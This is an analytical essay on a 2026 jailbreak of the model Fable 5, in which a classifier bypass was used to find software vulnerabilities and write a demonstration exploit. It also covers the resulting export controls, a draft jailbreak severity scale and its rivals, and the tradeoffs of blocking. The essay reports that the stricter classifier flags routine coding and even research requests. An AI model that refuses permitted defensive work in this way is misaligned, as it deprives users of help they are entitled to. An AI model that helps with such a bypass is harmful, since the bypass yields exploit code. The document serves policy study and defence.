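With the bypass, Fable 5 identified a number of vulnerabilities and wrote code that demonstrated how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave other models the same work. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration code.

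This is good evidence that the bypass gave attackers little extra capability, but Anthropic reported only that the other models could produce these results, not how often they did or at what cost. A model that finds a flaw on every attempt is more useful to an attacker than one that finds it once in 50 attempts.

Anthropic also showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and helped write the international standards for disclosing vulnerabilities. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with published flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Turning the models' output into working scripts took several manual steps. She describes no attempt to attack a live system, so the researchers apparently didn't test the later stages of an attack.

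Moussouris concluded that the researchers had asked for ordinary defensive work and that the order was misguided. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, agreed and called the ban absurd because security flaws are the most important bugs for a coding model to fix. He blamed non-technical decision-makers who had heard for months that models able to create attacks were uniquely dangerous and now seemed ready to ban any model that could help secure software.

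Anthropic chose Moussouris to read the research, which is a reason for some caution about her assessment, although she told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her. Techzine reports that more than a hundred security experts wanted the government to withdraw the order, but Moussouris said the colleagues who signed an open letter with her had not yet read the research. Their support is good evidence that defenders valued the model, but weak evidence of how dangerous the bypass was.

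### The price of the stricter filter

Moussouris argued that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that trying would only make the model worse for defenders. However, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and public access returned the next day.

The 99% figure covers one technique, so it does not show how well the classifier would stop others. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes the fix as a single filter, which the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reviewed before the government lifted the controls. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that judgment applied to the old safeguards too, the department's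 own specialists were less worried than the order implied.

The second part of Moussouris's prediction held up better. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though it gives no rate. This added to a burden users were already complaining about, since Fable 5 had a larger safety margin than any earlier Anthropic model. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris replies that routine coding and debugging is the daily work of defence. Flagged requests go to the weaker Opus 4.8, and most of the organisations that need help, probably including a town council with one technician, will never qualify for Mythos.

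Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that even its writer's request for recent research on jailbreaks triggered Fable 5's classifier, which passed the conversation to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic removed some of this burden in September, when it let all Fable 5.1 users run source-code searches. In June, Amazon's researchers had needed a bypass to get the results that led the government to shut off Fable 5. After the change, Anthropic's rules allowed most of those results, though not the demonstration exploit.

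### How the severity scale works

Anthropic blamed part of the dispute on the lack of a common standard for rating jailbreaks. In July it published an early draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels, from informational (CJS-0) through low, medium and high to critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

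The level depends on scores for four properties, which Anthropic calls axes.

| Axis | What it measures | What scores low | What scores high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Results that widely available tools or weaker models can match | Expert-level results, or a large speed-up for experts |
| Breadth | How many offensive tasks the technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many targets or kinds of attack |
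| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill with AI models it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a secret that a trusted researcher keeps | A technique that is already public |

Capability gain comes first because a score of zero ends the assessment and makes the jailbreak CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Unreliable output also lowers the capability gain score. If a model lists 50 supposed flaws and only an expert can pick out the two real ones, the attacker still has to supply the expertise.

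For any other jailbreak, the assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level, so high scores for breadth, ease and discoverability can partly make up for a small capability gain. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is critical, the highest level. Getting a model to produce a harmless textbook example of SQL injection, a common way to attack website databases, is informational, the lowest.

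The assessor can then use judgement to raise the level but never lower it. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising it: the jailbreak has produced something severe by itself, such as a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software; no fix is likely soon; or the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another open finding. The first reason addresses a weakness of adding scores, which is that a narrow, unreliable jailbreak scores low on two axes even though it may give an attacker the one thing they could not get elsewhere.

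Under these rules, the jailbreak in the Amazon report would probably be rated CJS-0, because weaker models could match its results. The four scores don't cover the government's broader worry that one small flaw might point to larger ones.

### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging component. The flaw became public in December 2021.

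If someone had jailbroken a capable model that month and got it to find Log4Shell before any other tool could, the capability gain would have been very large, since the attacker would have had a way into a huge number of systems that nobody knew to repair. A jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell today produces essentially the same output, but every scanner already detects the flaw, so the capability gain is zero. The assessment stops there, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

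The example shows that the scale rates what a jailbreak adds, not how dangerous the flaw is. A council that never installed the update could still lose its residents' records through Log4Shell, but the attacker would not need a jailbroken model, so the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. This is a sensible way to decide how urgently a developer should repair its filter, but the rating does not mean that the council is safe.

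If jailbreaks are graded by comparison with what other tools can do, and several companies release equally capable models, every jailbreak could score low even as the total danger rises.

### The target's defences

Anthropic says that severity should reflect real-world risk, but none of the four axes covers the target. Anthropic defines "ease of weaponization" as the effort and skill with AI models needed to reproduce the technique and get a working attack out of it. A jailbreak would therefore get the same rating whether it was used against a council that monitors its network at night or one that doesn't, although the attack might fail against the first and succeed against the second. The axes also leave out how hard it is for an attacker to get paid.

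This omission has a practical defence, since a developer that has just learned of a jailbreak must decide quickly and cannot know who will use it or against whom. But Resilient Cyber points out that the security industry has already tried a similar approach with CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. Organisations used the scores to decide what to repair first, although the scores don't reflect whether attackers are using a flaw or can reach the affected machine. One study found that choosing flaws by CVSS severity alone was equivalent to choosing them at random. CISA no longer bases its repair deadlines for federal agencies on CVSS.

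Resilient Cyber therefore argues that jailbreak ratings should include what the model can reach and do in its particular setting. A jailbroken customer-service chatbot and a jailbroken agent with control of a company's live systems pose very different risks, even if the technique is identical. The newsletter doubts that most organisations will make such adjustments themselves, since few did so with CVSS.

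CNAS proposes a scale that comes closer to measuring the execution gap. Three of its four axes, universality, unlocks and diffusion, roughly match Anthropic's breadth, capability gain and discoverability. The fourth, depth, has no direct equivalent. It measures whether a jailbreak works for one exchange, a whole conversation or a long task by an agent, and so how much of the remaining work the model can take over. Like Anthropic's scale, CNAS's leaves out the target's defences.

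Other scores are further from real attacks. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a company that collects jailbreaks from researchers, uses this formula:

score = 10 × (0.25 × V + 0.15 × M + 0.3 × R + 0.3 × F)

V is the share of vendors affected, M the share of models, R the share of subjects the technique works on, and F the average fidelity of the output. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak that affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects and has 80% fidelity scores 6.95 out of 10. A jailbreak scores higher if it works on more companies' models, but the formula has no term for whether the output helps an attacker more than a search engine would.

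### Ratings that go out of date

In the Log4Shell example, the rating falls as other tools improve. The Frontier Model Forum expects some advanced abilities to become commonplace defensive practice. Open-weight models quickly make such abilities more common. A jailbreak that unlocked all of Fable 5's hacking ability would have given attackers a very large capability gain in June, but the gain would be much smaller now that Kimi K3.1 Pro has matched Mythos 5 in some tests.

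A jailbreak's rating can also become too low as models improve. Suppose a jailbreak in June needed an expert to correct the model's mistakes and link the steps together. If the same technique works on a newer model that corrects its own mistakes, capability gain and ease of weaponization both rise, even though the jailbreak hasn't changed. Agents improved fast enough during 2026 to make this a practical problem. CSIS already describes AI as finding and exploiting flaws faster, and on a larger scale, than teams of human experts.

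So a CJS level needs a date, a named model and a list of the tools the model was compared with. The rule against lowering a score makes more sense as a limit on judgement within one assessment than as a permanent ban on lower ratings, which would contradict the Log4Shell example. A new assessment could still reach a lower level.

### Who should do the grading

A developer that rates jailbreaks of its own model has an interest in low ratings, since a high one could lead to lost sales or a government order. The rule that judgement can only raise a level gives some protection, but the developer can still choose low scores for the four axes.

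Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of the large developers before release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, he complains that developers listen to reports but dispute their severity, set their own timetable for repairs and do not guarantee that they will act at all.

The newsletter Resilient Cyber compares AI companies owning the scale to software vendors scoring their own vulnerabilities, and favors having an independent body run it. One candidate is OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses. It is developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The newsletter's writer is a founding member of that project, so he or she is not neutral either.

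CNAS proposes that the government rate jailbreaks. CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak, test it on models across the industry and rate it. Depending on the rating, the response would range from repairing the filter to checking users' identities to cutting off public access. This process might have prevented the June shutdown, because testing other models would have shown how little the bypass added. But a government may have reasons other than risk to give a jailbreak a high rating. Officials in June acted before any such comparison was public, and Axios describes a long-running dispute between the administration and Anthropic.

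The best protection is probably to have several parties check whatever scores they can. Anyone with the Amazon report could give the same code to GPT-5.5 and see whether it finds the flaws, so capability gain is easier to verify than most of the scale's other axes. It is also the axis that can end an assessment. Breadth is harder to verify, because a tester who fails to extend a jailbreak to new tasks may not have tried the right ones.

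In late November, after five months of discussion, Anthropic still called the scale an early draft and did not yet have the common standard it wanted. It has set up a programme for researchers to submit jailbreaks and a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It has also promised the US government earlier access to major new models and their safeguards. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke of working with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. One of Axios' sources called the new arrangement a licensing regime in all but name because no law required that approval.

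### When blocking is worth the cost

An example with invented numbers shows how the execution gap affects the choice of filter. Suppose a model receives 10,000 requests of one kind, one from someone who wants to break into a town council's systems. A successful break-in would cost the council $1 million. Blocking all 10,000 requests would cost the honest users 50 cents each in lost time, or about $5,000 in total.

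| Invented case | Rise in the attacker's chance of success if the model helps | Expected harm that blocking prevents | Cost of blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide gap: the attacker must do most of the work | 0.1 percentage points | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| Narrow gap: an agent does most of the work | 5 points | $50,000 | $5,000 |
| Narrow gap, but an unguarded model is nearly as good | 0.2 points more than the other model gives | $2,000 | $5,000 |

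Blocking is worthwhile only in the second case. The filter and the requests are the same in all three cases, so a developer has to estimate how much work the attacker still has to do and what other models offer to choose a sensible safety margin. The third case is close to Moussouris's argument about Fable 5, while the second is closer to what officials seem to have feared.

Giving vetted defenders access to a less guarded model reduces the cost of blocking everyone else. If half of the honest users could move to that model, blocking the public version would cost about $2,500, but it would still not be worthwhile in the first or third case.

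### The pause on new releases

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that whether someone can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them. He does not cite the work an attacker would still have to do as a protection. A company that expected this work to stop most misuse would have less reason to hold its models back.

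The announcement also included a separate delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no particular incident led to that delay. It could last longer if Amodei is not satisfied with progress by January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). The pause on releases depends on the filters and has no fixed length.

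Amodei now wants a law that would block models whose safeguards have not kept up with their abilities. This is compatible with Anthropic's strong objection in June, when the government made it withdraw a model. Weaker models could match what the June bypass produced, but a successful jailbreak of a new and more capable model could give attackers something they cannot get anywhere else. The first axis of the CJS scale is meant to measure that advantage. Anthropic also said in June that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process.

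The pause may have hurt the company less than it appears to. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic was facing mounting criticism from the AI safety community and that its shares rose on the news. The pause also does nothing about models that are already public. Because open-weight models are only months behind, holding back a new model delays the spread of its abilities by months at most if other developers keep going.

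Even at the usual pace of patching, website owners can make many repairs in those months. Installing an update stops every attacker who relies on the flaw it fixes, with or without AI, while a better filter stops only some jailbreaks of one company's models. CNAS recommends that when a jailbreak gives many more people the ability to attack, the government help protect the likely targets as well as press the developer for a fix. But somebody has to find the flaws before owners can repair them, and the newest models are the best at finding them. Anthropic's pause covers only general release, so the company can still give a new model to defenders before attackers have anything comparable.
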